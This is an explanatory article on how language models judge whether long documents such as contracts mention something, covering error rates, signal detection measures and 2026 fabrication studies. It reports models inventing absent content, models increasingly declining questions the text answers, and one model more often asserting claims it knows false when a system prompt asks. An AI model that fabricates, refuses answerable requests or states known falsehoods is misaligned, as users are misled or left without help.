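# How language models answer whether a long document mentions something

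## What it means to ask whether a document mentions something

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People give these models whole documents and ask what is in them, such as whether a lease allows pets or whether a set of board minutes mentions a loan. These are existence questions, meaning questions about whether a text contains or mentions a given thing. A model can wrongly confirm or wrongly deny that the thing is there. Researchers have measured both errors, and their figures differ widely. To compare the figures, we need to know what each researcher counted as a mention, how they worded the question, and what the reported rate measures.

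### One contract and four outcomes

A user might ask a model whether a forty-page distribution agreement contains a non-compete clause, which bars one party from competing with the other. The agreement either has such a clause or doesn't, and the model answers yes or no.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clause present | hit | missed mention |
| Clause absent | false confirmation | correct absence claim |

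A model can give a false confirmation without using the word "yes". If the agreement has no non-compete clause and the model replies that the non-compete lasts two years, the reply implies that the clause exists. The reply is also a fabrication, because it gives a specific detail, the duration, that is not in the text.

One passage is enough to prove that the agreement contains a non-compete clause. The model quotes it, and the lawyer turns to page 31 and reads it. Proving that the agreement has no such clause requires checking all forty pages, because the claim is about every passage. An absence claim is therefore only as reliable as its coverage, the part of the text that a person or program examined before answering. A lawyer who receives a false confirmation with a page reference can find the mistake in a minute, whereas a missed mention gives the lawyer no page to check.

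People who label contracts by hand run into the same difficulty. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes the labelling of 510 commercial contracts. Law students marked the clauses, then searched again by keyword. Next, the students and attorneys checked clauses that a commercial program had flagged but the humans had not. They repeated this check until nearly all of the program's extra finds were wrong.

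### What counts as a mention

A document can mention something without naming it. An agreement may provide that the distributor "shall not, during the Term, sell similar goods made by others", which a lawyer would call a non-compete, but a search for the word "non-compete" would not find that clause. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues, 2025) defines a text's content as the set of questions it can answer, so two texts in different words have the same content if they answer the same questions. By that test, an agreement contains a non-compete if a reader can work out from it who must not compete, with whom and for how long.

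Implied terms are harder. Suppose the agreement obliges the distributor to devote all its premises and staff to the supplier's goods. No sentence forbids selling a rival's goods, but the distributor cannot sell them without breaking that obligation. The restriction follows from the words, so the question can be answered from the text. A term that a court would read into the agreement from a statute comes from outside the document, so a model that reports it as part of the text makes a false confirmation even if it states the law correctly.

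An agreement may refer to "the non-competition obligations in Annex C". If Annex C is in the file, the answer is there. If the user uploaded only the main body, the text mentions a non-compete without containing one, and the most useful reply is to point out that the annex is missing. Definitions create the same dependence on a smaller scale. In *ContractNLI*, a study of 607 non-disclosure agreements, Koreeda and Manning (2021) discuss a clause that lets the recipient share information only with its "Representatives". Whether outside advisers may see the information depends on a definition elsewhere in the agreement. Their model handled such definitions about as well as clauses that needed none, but in 28% of the cases they examined, the evidence for an answer lay in separate places, sometimes pages apart. Human readers often need more than a single sentence too. For *Generating Clarification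 Questions for Disambiguating Contracts* (2024), annotators who were not lawyers checked whether the rest of the contract defined the terms and references in 1,000 sentences, and they marked 524 as ambiguous.

A contract can have a heading such as "14. Non-Competition" with only the word "Reserved" below it. The agreement then mentions non-competition, but that section imposes no duty on any party. Redaction produces a similar gap. Companies that file contracts with the US securities regulator may black out sensitive parts, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept these redactions in their labels, so a date with the day removed became "1/[]/2020". The contract still has a date clause, but the day is missing, and a model that fills it in is making it up.

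A statement that something does not apply is the most likely to cause trouble. If an agreement says "Nothing in this Agreement prevents the Distributor from selling competing goods," the answer to "Does the agreement mention restrictions on competition?" is yes, but the answer to "Does it contain a non-compete?" is no. A tester who treats the two questions as one will mark some correct answers as wrong. Exceptions have a similar effect, but they lift a restriction only partly. Koreeda and Manning cite a clause that forbids disclosure to anyone "except its employees or partners", which permits disclosure to the people the user may be asking about. They found exceptions within one sentence or list item in 12% of cases and in a separate place in 7%. Exceptions within the sentence reduced their 2021 model's accuracy on the less common answer from 77% to 40%.

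One passage can prove that the agreement mentions a restriction. To know that the restriction holds, a reader must also know that no exception to it appears anywhere else, which is an absence claim.

### Three ways of asking

A user can ask "Does the agreement contain a non-compete?", "Quote the passage on non-competition", or "How long does the non-compete last?" All three depend on whether the agreement contains a non-compete, but they tend to lead to different mistakes.

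A yes/no question produces the cleanest data but gives the user nothing to check. If the user asks for a quotation, they can search the document to see whether the model invented it. That search won't catch a false confirmation based on a near-match, which is a real passage that resembles what the user asked about but isn't an instance of it. For example, a model asked whether a contract contains a non-compete clause might say yes and quote a non-solicitation clause, which bars a party from recruiting the other's staff or soliciting its customers and often appears beside a non-compete.

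The question "How long does the non-compete last?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that there is a non-compete. Any direct answer accepts that presupposition. If the agreement has no such clause, the model has to reject the question as asked in order to be right. Users can ask such questions without intending to mislead the model. Annotators for *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions from two existing collections, and one of their categories was questions with an incorrect presupposition.

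Large-scale testing of models with unanswerable questions goes back to *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced the dataset SQuAD 2.0. In the earlier version of SQuAD, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could score well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the phrase answered it. Some other datasets had included unanswerable questions, but software had generated most of them, and they were easy to spot. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid people to write 53,775 new ones. Each had to be on the topic of its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph lists several conservation laws, including a 1937 treaty on whaling that it does not name and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the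 1937 treaty?" presupposes that the paragraph gives a name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

The best system of 2018 scored 66.3 on this test and humans scored 89.5, on a scale of 100 that measures overlap with the right answer. The same design had scored 85.8 on the old version. A program that declined every question would have scored 48.9. When machines and humans wrongly answered unanswerable questions, they gave the planted near-match about half the time. The test was also harder because people wrote the unanswerable questions. The three systems the researchers tried scored between 14 and 22 points higher when software wrote them. The researchers checked 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions and found that the paragraph did answer 7 of them, so people had wrongly judged that an answer was missing from a text only a few sentences long. By 2021, models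 had overtaken humans on the test, as Hendrycks and colleagues noted. But a model that does well on a paragraph may still do badly on a forty-page agreement.

### Absence, falsity and abstention

An answer of "no" could mean that a document contradicts a statement or that it doesn't mention it. Koreeda and Manning separate these cases by asking a system to decide whether a contract entails a statement, contradicts it, or does not mention it. One of their 17 statements is that the recipient of confidential information shall not reverse engineer objects that embody it. An agreement that bans reverse engineering entails the statement, and an agreement that expressly permits reverse engineering contradicts it. If an agreement has nothing on the subject, the label is "not mentioned".

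The answer to "Does the agreement forbid reverse engineering?" is "no" both for the agreement that permits it and for the one that says nothing about it, though the recipient's position is quite different. Under the first, the recipient has written permission, while under the second, the recipient has to find out what the general law allows. If the question is instead "Does the agreement mention reverse engineering?", entailment and contradiction both count as a mention, and "no" is correct only for "not mentioned". The labelling scheme also reflects the asymmetry of proof, since annotators had to mark supporting passages for entailment and contradiction but had none to mark for "not mentioned".

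Datasets that label every question "yes" or "no" hide the difference between a passage that supports "no" and one that doesn't answer the question. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) had annotators recheck questions from two such datasets, and they judged 9% of one and 13% of the other to be unanswerable. In one example, the question is whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage about Nintendo 64 games never mentions Australia. Answering "no" would claim that the games don't work there, which the passage gives no reason to believe.

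The fact that a document doesn't mention something can be what the user needs to know. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 questions that companies' privacy policies left unanswered. Of the relevant, clearly worded questions, 95.7% concerned something that a reader could reasonably have expected the policy to cover. In such cases, the user learns something about the company from the answer "the policy does not address this."

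A model that replies "I cannot tell from this document" abstains. It asserts neither presence nor absence, so its reply cannot turn out to be false in the way an absence claim can. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not need this distinction, because a system earned full marks on an unanswerable question by returning nothing, which could mean either "the paragraph has no answer" or "no comment". The difference matters little for a single paragraph, which the system had certainly processed in full. With a long agreement, how far a "no" can be trusted depends on how much of it the model has covered, so the user needs to know whether the model is reporting an absence or abstaining.

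### What a "yes" is worth

The hit rate is the share of present items that the model reports as present. The false-confirmation rate is the share of absent items that it reports as present. Neither gives the number a lawyer wants on reading a "yes", which is the chance that this "yes" is right. That number is precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and it depends on how common the item is:

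precision = (hit rate × share present) / (hit rate × share present + false-confirmation rate × share absent)

Suppose a model has a hit rate of 95% and a false-confirmation rate of 20%, and a lawyer asks it whether a document mentions each of 100 items. If 30 of the items are present, the model confirms on average 28.5 of them and 14 of the 70 absent ones, so about 67% of its "yes" answers are right. If only 2 are present, it confirms on average 1.9 of them and 19.6 of the 98 absent ones, so about 9% of its "yes" answers are right. The percentage falls because fewer of the items are present, even though the model's error rates are the same.

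Many kinds of clause appear in few contracts. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counted how often each of 41 kinds of clause occurs in 102 contracts. A non-compete appears in 23 of them, and a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises a customer terms as good as anyone else's, appears in 3. For the model in the example, precision would be about 58% on non-competes and about 13% on most-favoured-nation clauses. Every contract names its parties, so that item has no absent cases and its false-confirmation rate is undefined. These counts treat a clause as absent if the annotators marked nothing. Tekin points out that annotators can overlook a clause, in which case a correct "yes" is counted as a false confirmation.

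A program can also easily score perfectly on one rate by never reporting a clause. Tekin tested an older program that picks out passages from contracts, including clauses on source-code escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software's code. The program never reported an escrow clause, so its false-confirmation rate was zero across the 101 contracts without one, but it missed the one contract that had it.

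### Separating ability from lean

A model that confirms too often may be bad at telling present items from absent ones, or it may just say "yes" readily. Psychologists met the same problem in experiments where people report whether they heard a faint tone, and used signal detection theory to address it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the standard version in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. On each trial, the subject has some internal quantity, such as apparent loudness, that tends to be higher when the tone is present. The subject answers "yes" whenever this quantity exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate (a false alarm corresponds to a false confirmation here). One rate can improve without worsening the other only if the "tone" and "no tone" values overlap less.

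Both parts are visible in Tekin's program, which scores every candidate passage relative to "no answer" and returns the passages that score above a cutoff. Tekin set the cutoffs aiming to recover 90% of the labelled passages in a separate set of contracts, with no limit on false confirmations. With those cutoffs, the program returned at least one passage for 45.4% of the questions whose item was absent.

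Two formulas recover ability and lean from the two rates. Both use z, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Sensitivity, the ability to tell present from absent, is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-confirmation rate)

and the criterion is

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-confirmation rate)] / 2

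A d' of 0 means that the model cannot tell present from absent at all. A negative c means a lean towards "yes", and a positive c a lean towards "no". For the model with rates of 95% and 20%, d' is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.49 before rounding, and c is about −0.40. Compare a model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-confirmation rate of 5%:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
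| False-confirmation rate | 20% | 5% |
| d' | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| c | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Precision, 30 of 100 present | 67% | 87% |
| Precision, 2 of 100 present | 9% | 25% |
| Items missed, 30 of 100 present | 1.5 | 6 |

The models are equally able, but Model A leans toward answering yes and Model B toward answering no. Accuracy alone would not show this, because it depends on how many of the items are present. With 30 of 100 items present, Model B gets 90.5 answers right and Model A 84.5. With 70 present, Model A gets 90.5 right and Model B 84.5. Two researchers will therefore rank the models differently, without either making a mistake, if one tests mostly absent items and the other mostly present ones.

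A lean can be useful. A lawyer who will check every "yes" anyway may prefer Model A because it misses fewer mentions. We also can't tell from c where a lean comes from. A negative c could come from answer bias, which is a lean towards one answer word whatever the text contains, or from a model counting loose resemblances as mentions.

The formulas assume that the internal quantity follows a normal curve with the same spread for present and absent items. Stanislaw and Todorov note that testing this assumption requires graded confidence ratings, not just yes/no answers. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers commonly count zero errors as half an error, which gives a rate of 0.5 divided by the number of trials. Small samples also leave the true rate uncertain. Tekin's program made no false confirmations on the 19 contracts without a governing-law clause, but its true rate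 could still be as high as about 17%. Finally, d' depends on the test items as well as the model, so it will fall if a tester fills the set with near-matches, even though the model has not changed.

### Long texts and the needle test

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and context length is the number of tokens a model receives at once. The non-disclosure agreements that Koreeda and Manning used averaged about 2,250 tokens, and 86% of them were too long for their 2021 model to process at once. Context lengths in the millions of tokens have since become common, according to Chroma, a company that makes a database for AI applications. A user can now supply an entire contract file at once, so a "no" is a claim about the whole file.

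The usual check on long-text reading is the needle-in-a-haystack test. In the version from the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Evals collection, *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, the tester hides a random statement, the needle, in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it, then repeats this at different depths and text lengths. Chroma objects that the task mostly rewards matching words in the question to words in the text, which is seldom so easy in real documents. *Beyond the Haystack*, by Xia, Srikumar and colleagues, tested recall of references in US court opinions and found a consistent gap between needle scores and actual performance. A more important limit for questions about whether a document mentions something is that the needle is always there, so the test measures hits and missed mentions but not false confirmations. A model could pass at every length and still say yes to half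 the questions about things the text doesn't contain. Measuring false confirmations requires asking about statements that were never inserted.

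## How often models report content that a long document lacks

In 2026, two researchers each ran a large test of how language models answer questions about content missing from a document, and their results are hard to reconcile. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, found that the median model invented an answer about a quarter of the time, even with the shortest texts in the test. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found no invented answers in 5,760 attempts, some on texts of half a million tokens.

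Careless labelling can't explain the difference, because both researchers generated their texts with a program and so knew exactly what each text lacked. But they tested different models, left out different things, and may have worded their questions and marked the answers differently.

### Texts with known gaps

Roig, who works at the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, describes the method in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026). It begins with a database of made-up people, properties and companies. A program fills templates with the entries to produce leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The database records which optional clauses each lease has and which it lacks, so the program can also write the questions and the answer key.

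Most of the questions concern facts that the documents contain. The others are probes, which test whether the model invents an answer. Some probes are about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents. The name comes from the same pool as the names in the documents, so it looks as if it belongs there. Other probes are about an optional item that one document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct answer to a probe is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent, and the fabrication rate is the share of probes that the model gets wrong.

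Each of these probes carries a presupposition, so a model that answers "$300" to "What is the pet deposit?" falsely confirms the presupposition as well as fabricating a figure. People do ask such questions. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that about 21% of naturally occurring unanswerable questions carry an unverifiable presupposition. Roig's question types do not include plain existence questions, such as "Does this lease have a pet clause?", on which a model might do better or worse.

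Eliav, at the Machine Human Intelligence Lab, generated a fictional reference work called the Book of Veyra. It has entries on 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, all with invented names. An entry on a solar system gives facts such as the name of its star, its discoverer and its diameter. Eliav cut the book to six lengths, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and asked three types of question:

- Recall questions ask for a fact that the text states.
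- False-premise questions give a wrong value and ask the model to confirm it. One example is "The star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide. Is that right?", when the true figure is 412.
- Absent-fact questions ask for something that the text never states about an entity it does describe.

### Fabrication rates in business documents

Roig tested 35 of the open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) available around Christmas 2025. The shortest text was 32,000 tokens (32K), about as long as fourteen of the non-disclosure agreements that Koreeda and Manning labelled. Roig also tested 26 of the models at 128K and 11 at 200K, leaving out those not built for texts that long. For some of the models, the table gives the share of probes on which each fabricated an answer.

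| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny | 78.3% | 85.8% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 was the best model at 32K and Granite 4.0 Tiny the worst. The median rate was just under 26%, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. Five of 26 did at 128K, and none of 11 did at 200K. These are best-case figures, because Roig ran each model at several settings and the table shows only its lowest rate. Someone who hasn't benchmarked a model won't know which setting produces that rate.

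Roig calls context length the strongest driver of fabrication. The figures support that at 200K, but less clearly at 128K. Roig tested fewer models at each longer length, so medians across all models are a poor guide to the effect of length. Among the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the median fabrication rate was 23% at 32K, 22% at 128K and 41% at 200K.

GLM 4.6 shows the sharpest increase in reporting content that the document lacks. Its rate rose from 7% to 14% at 128K, then to about 70% at 200K, a length the model nominally supports. It could still use some of the text at 200K, where it answered 58% of the questions about facts in a single document.

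Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128K than at 32K. Roig points out that three of them (Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 4.0 Small and Llama 3.2 1B) performed poorly overall. If a weak model replies "Unknown" more often to every question, including those it should answer, its fabrication rate will fall even though it is no better at recognising absent content. This explanation fits GLM 4.7 less well, because it had the seventh-highest overall accuracy at 128K. Its fabrication rate fell from 16% at 32K to 10% at 128K but rose to 47% at 200K, so testing only the two shorter lengths would have given a misleading picture of the third.

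Model size was also a poor predictor of fabrication. The Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) did better than the smaller versions, but the 70-billion version did worse than the 8-billion one. Roig infers that a model's resistance to fabrication comes mainly from how its developer trained it.

Many developers set a model's temperature to zero, hoping for more factual answers. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Roig compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. Zero gave the least fabrication in 42 of them, and one of the higher temperatures did better in the other 48. The differences were often small. For GLM 4.6 at 200K, choosing the temperature with the least fabrication instead of the one with the best overall accuracy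 lowered the fabrication rate from 71.6% to 69.5%.

Temperature clearly affected a different fault, in which the model repeats itself until it runs out of space. At 200K, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.6% of its answers at temperature zero and in 0.05% at the highest temperature. Setting the temperature to zero for a long document may therefore produce more failed answers without reducing the number of invented ones.

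All these rates depend heavily on the set of questions. Qwen3 Next fabricated on 41% of probes at 32K in Roig's earlier study and on 7% in the later one. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 20.5% and 6.4%. The earlier 32K test had only about eleven probes. Roig asked each of them eight times, which shows how consistent a model is on those questions but not how it would do on others. Roig attributes the high Qwen3 Next figure to this shortage of questions. In a separate run with 150 probes per set, the same model's rate was between 18% and 22%. The later study used many more questions, so its figures deserve more weight, though a gap of a few points between two models still means little.

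### Finding facts and inventing them

One might expect a model that reads documents well to notice when something is missing. Roig measured reading skill as the share of questions about a single document that the model answered correctly, and called this grounding. Grounding is stricter than a hit rate because the model has to give the right value as well as recognise that the item is present. The figures below use the setting that gave each model its best overall accuracy at 32K.

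| Model | Grounding | Fabrication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B are about equally good at finding facts, but Llama fabricates nine times as often. If half of a user's questions were about things the documents lack, more than a third of Llama's specific answers would be fabricated, compared with 5 or 6% of GLM 4.5 Air's. The two models would score about the same on a needle test, which only has questions about things that are present.

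The two measures are somewhat related. All seven models with fabrication rates below 10% also had grounding above 90%, and the models with the weakest grounding tended to fabricate a lot. So good grounding seems to be necessary for a low fabrication rate but is not enough on its own.

### No fabrications, many refusals

Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and two open-weight Qwen models run locally. Sonnet and Gemini received texts of up to 512K tokens, and the other three received up to 128K. None of the five gave a specific answer to a question about a fact that was absent from the text.

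Eliav got the 5,760 responses by asking several models roughly 120 distinct questions, three times each, in four layouts of the same text. If each question counts as one trial, observing no fabrications is still compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 3%. The result therefore doesn't show that models never fabricate, but even 3% is far below Roig's 26%.

The models rarely agreed with false premises either. The highest rate for any combination of model, length and layout was 8.3% (5 of 60 responses), for the larger Qwen model at 128K. Eliav read all 19 cases of agreement in the dataset and confirmed that each one accepted the wrong value.

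The models declined to answer more often as the text grew longer. The table gives the share of false-premise questions they declined. The text always contains the true value, so the models could have corrected the user.

| Model | 2K | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
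| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | not tested | not tested |

Each length had its own questions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the change along a row. To check, Eliav also asked the same 20 questions at every length, and refusals still rose.

These refusals complicate the finding of no fabrication because Eliav's scoring treats declining as the correct response to an absent-fact question. A model that declined every question would score perfectly on the absent-fact ones without using the document, as Eliav acknowledges in a footnote. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* similarly observes that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors.

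The other results show that the models were not refusing every question. Up to 64K tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered nearly every recall question correctly, declined almost none of the false-premise questions, and fabricated nothing, so it must have been distinguishing stated facts from unstated ones. The results for Haiku at 128K are less clear. It declined 90% of the false-premise questions, but in three of the four layouts it answered between 82% and 87% of the recall questions correctly. Being offered a wrong value seems to have made it more likely to decline.

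Haiku's recall at 128K fell to 38% in the fourth layout, plain text without headings or bullet marks. The facts and line breaks were the same as in the version with headings. Sonnet 5's recall at 512K was instead higher in plain text (87%) than with headings (67%). Three-quarters of its wrong answers with headings were statements that it had "insufficient information".

A user could read that phrase as the model declining to answer or as a claim that the document lacks the content, which would be wrong here. Eliav counts it as a refusal either way. Someone checking whether a contract has a particular clause still can't rely on a model that stops inventing clauses but gives this reply about clauses that are there.

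### Five passages that don't contain the answer

In another test, which used short texts, models usually recognised that the answer was missing. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, generated 959 questions, mostly on general knowledge, that require combining facts from several passages. They withheld the useful passages and gave each model five others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognised that the passages did not contain the answer more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 nano did so about 94% of the time.

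A similarity search picked the five passages because they resembled the useful ones, and a language model then classified them as irrelevant. They could therefore share a topic with the question, but they contained little that could be mistaken for an answer. This makes the test much easier than checking whether one lease in a stack mentions a pet deposit when several of the others do.

The models also failed in a different way. When a model didn't notice that the passages lacked the answer, it answered from what it had learned in training, and sometimes that answer was true. Brehme and Jatowt still rightly counted this as an error, because the user had asked what the passages supported. The models Roig and Eliav tested couldn't have learned the answer to a question about a fictional tenant or star in training, so any value they made up had to come from somewhere else.

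### Why the two results differ

The models' age is the most obvious explanation. Roig tested models as old as Llama 3.1, released in 2024, while Eliav tested models that were current in mid-2026. Developers may have trained newer models to report when something is missing, as Eliav suspects. Eliav suggests that penalties for confident errors during training could explain both the lack of fabrication and the increase in refusals.

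Age may not explain everything. Newer versions were sometimes worse in Roig's data, where GLM 4.5 fabricated on 1% of probes at 32K, GLM 4.6 on 7% and GLM 4.7 on 16%. Brehme and Jatowt tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small 2025 model about as old as many of Roig's, and it almost never failed on five passages. A model of that age can therefore recognise missing information if the task is easy enough.

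Whether a model is open-weight or commercial doesn't explain the difference either. Eliav's two Qwen models are open-weight and of moderate size, and they fabricated nothing even with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Two Qwen3 models of similar size in Roig's study, with 30 and 32 billion parameters, fabricated on 36% and 21% of probes. The two studies may have used different versions of Qwen, so the models' age could still explain the difference, but the results show that Qwen models can do either.

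The type of missing information may matter more. Eliav's absent-fact questions are about an entity that the book describes, so the model has to find one entry and notice that it lacks the fact. Some of Roig's probes are about an entity that appears in none of the documents, so the model has to check every document to be sure of the answer. Roig's other probes are about missing fields and are more like Eliav's questions, since the model only has to check one lease. Roig reports a single rate for both kinds of probe, so the published figures don't show which kind produced most of the fabrication.

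The rest of the text could also matter, because near-matches, such as the same kind of fact about someone else, make absence harder to recognise. Roig's documents probably contain more of them than the Book of Veyra does. Only some of Roig's leases have a pet clause, so a document that lacks a pet deposit for one tenant can contain pet deposits for others. In the Book of Veyra, every solar system has the same set of attributes. If the text lacks a fact about one system, it probably lacks that fact about all of them, and the model would have no value from another system to report by mistake.

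*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* offers evidence that the form of a question can change the outcome. It compares unsupported premises that a model can use to work out an answer with equally unsupported premises that it can't use. The models adopted only the usable ones, and they tended to check when information was obviously missing. Eliav's absent-fact questions seem to present obvious gaps of this kind. A question about a non-existent tenant's rent could work more like a usable premise, because it gives the model a name and a specific thing to report. This is a guess about how the finding carries over, since neither Roig nor Eliav sorted questions this way.

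The instructions may also explain part of the gap between the studies. Roig's questions include directions about the form of the answer, such as "Reply with only the number". If a question about a missing pet deposit included that direction, the model would have to disobey it to answer correctly. Eliav's paper doesn't print the prompt, but the recurring phrase "insufficient information" suggests that the prompt may have offered it as a permitted reply. If it did, part of the gap comes from one set of models being explicitly allowed to say that the information was missing. Eliav has published the test code, so the wording is easy to check.

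Scoring probably explains the least. Roig's key might mark some harmless replies as fabrication, such as "$0" for a pet deposit that the lease doesn't mention. But GLM 4.5 went wrong on only 1.2% of probes under the same key, so the key must accept at least the usual ways of saying something is missing. Strict marking could explain a median of 26% only if most of the other models phrased their correct answers in unusual ways.

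The difference in what was missing looks like the stronger explanation, and the models' age comes second. But the two studies have no model in common, so the evidence can't separate these causes.

### The strongest models of 2026

Eliav's results do not cover the most capable models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was not Anthropic's strongest model when Eliav tested it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has sections on false premises and on "input hallucinations", which are cases where the model misdescribes its input.

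*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of that card from April 2026, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work with tools that the model doesn't have. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. The summary gives Mythos Preview a score of 84.8% for avoiding such hallucinations, so about one response in seven went wrong. A missing attachment is presumably easier for a strong model to notice than a missing clause, because the whole document is absent, so the score is a reason not to assume that Eliav's zero extends to stronger models. It isn't a fabrication rate for long documents, though, because neither set asks about an item missing from a text the model was given.

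A later Anthropic card suggests that instructions matter for the strongest models as well. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often follows a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) that asks it to assert claims it knows to be false. That test doesn't involve searching a document, but a model in a contract-review product told never to leave a field blank could produce fabrications that a test with neutral instructions would miss.

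### How to settle the disagreement

The easiest step, which needs no new experiment, is to calculate separate fabrication rates for missing entities and missing fields from the raw answers Roig has promised to release. If nearly all the fabrication concerns missing entities, the two studies hardly conflict, because Eliav never asked about those. If missing fields produce just as much, the difference in questions doesn't explain the conflicting results.

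The next step would be to swap the models between the two studies. A researcher could use Eliav's code to run Llama 3.1 70B, which fabricates on about half of Roig's probes, on the Book of Veyra. A rate near zero would show that the questions, the prompt or the text caused the difference between the studies' results, while a rate near one half would suggest that the models did. Running Claude Sonnet 5 and the two newer Qwen models on Roig's leases would test the same thing and be more useful to people choosing a model now.

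Even a clear result from the swap would not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the text. To do that, the researcher would use both kinds of probe with the same models and documents, once with explicit permission to answer "not stated" and once with a demand for a number. The test should also include an equal number of questions about items that are present and count how often the models refuse to answer them.

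## How often models miss content that is there

A model's reply that an agreement has no non-compete is useful only if the model would have found one had it been there. Suppose again that 30 of 100 items are present and that the model falsely confirms 20% of the absent ones. With a hit rate of 95%, about 97% of its "no" answers are right. With a hit rate of 56%, 81% are right. With a hit rate of 26%, only 72% are right, close to the 70% a lawyer would get by answering "absent" to every item without reading the document.

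Misses are harder to notice when the items are rare. If only 2 of the 100 items are present and a model misses half of them, almost 99% of its "no" answers are still correct, because nearly all the items are absent. But a lawyer using that model to find the one contract with an unusual clause would have about a 50% chance of missing it.

The hit rates of 56% and 26% come from a 2025 test of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, on texts of 32,000 tokens. It scored above 98% when the questions used the same words as the text.

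### Questions that share no words with the passage

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a needle test that a model cannot pass by matching words. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House," and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The answer is Yuki, but the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony.

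The researchers hid 58 such pairs in text spliced together from ten books, after removing sentences that could suggest another answer. They tested each pair at 26 positions in each of five versions of the text, for 7,540 trials per length. They also measured each model's base score on texts of 1,000 tokens or less, to check that it could answer the questions.

At 32K, ten of the twelve models lost at least half of their base score. GPT-4o did best, falling from 99.3% to 69.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87.6% to 29.8%.

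At 32K tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5% on questions that used the needle's own words, 56.2% on questions that needed one step of inference and 25.9% on questions that needed two. When the one-step and two-step questions came with four characters' names to choose from, including the right one, its scores rose to 93.1% and 87.2%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. So the model could make the inference, but it had trouble finding the needle when the question contained no matching word to look for.

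Modarressi and colleagues blame attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier parts of a text as it produces each new word. They argue that a repeated word gives attention a strong signal, while a looser association gives a weak one that gets lost among more tokens. In an experiment that supports this, they kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and added text before it, so the distance between needle and question stayed the same. Scores on two-step questions still fell as the text grew.

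Asking Llama to reason step by step raised its two-step score at 32K tokens only a little, from 25.9% to 34.3%. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1, an early model built to reason before answering, scored 99.9% on short texts but 31.1% at 32K.

The test probably overstates how often a model would answer "no" if asked whether any character has been to Dresden. In the test, the model must name the character who has been there, and it gets no credit for naming the wrong one. The same model might answer "yes" to the yes-or-no question based on the wrong sentence, and that would count as a hit.

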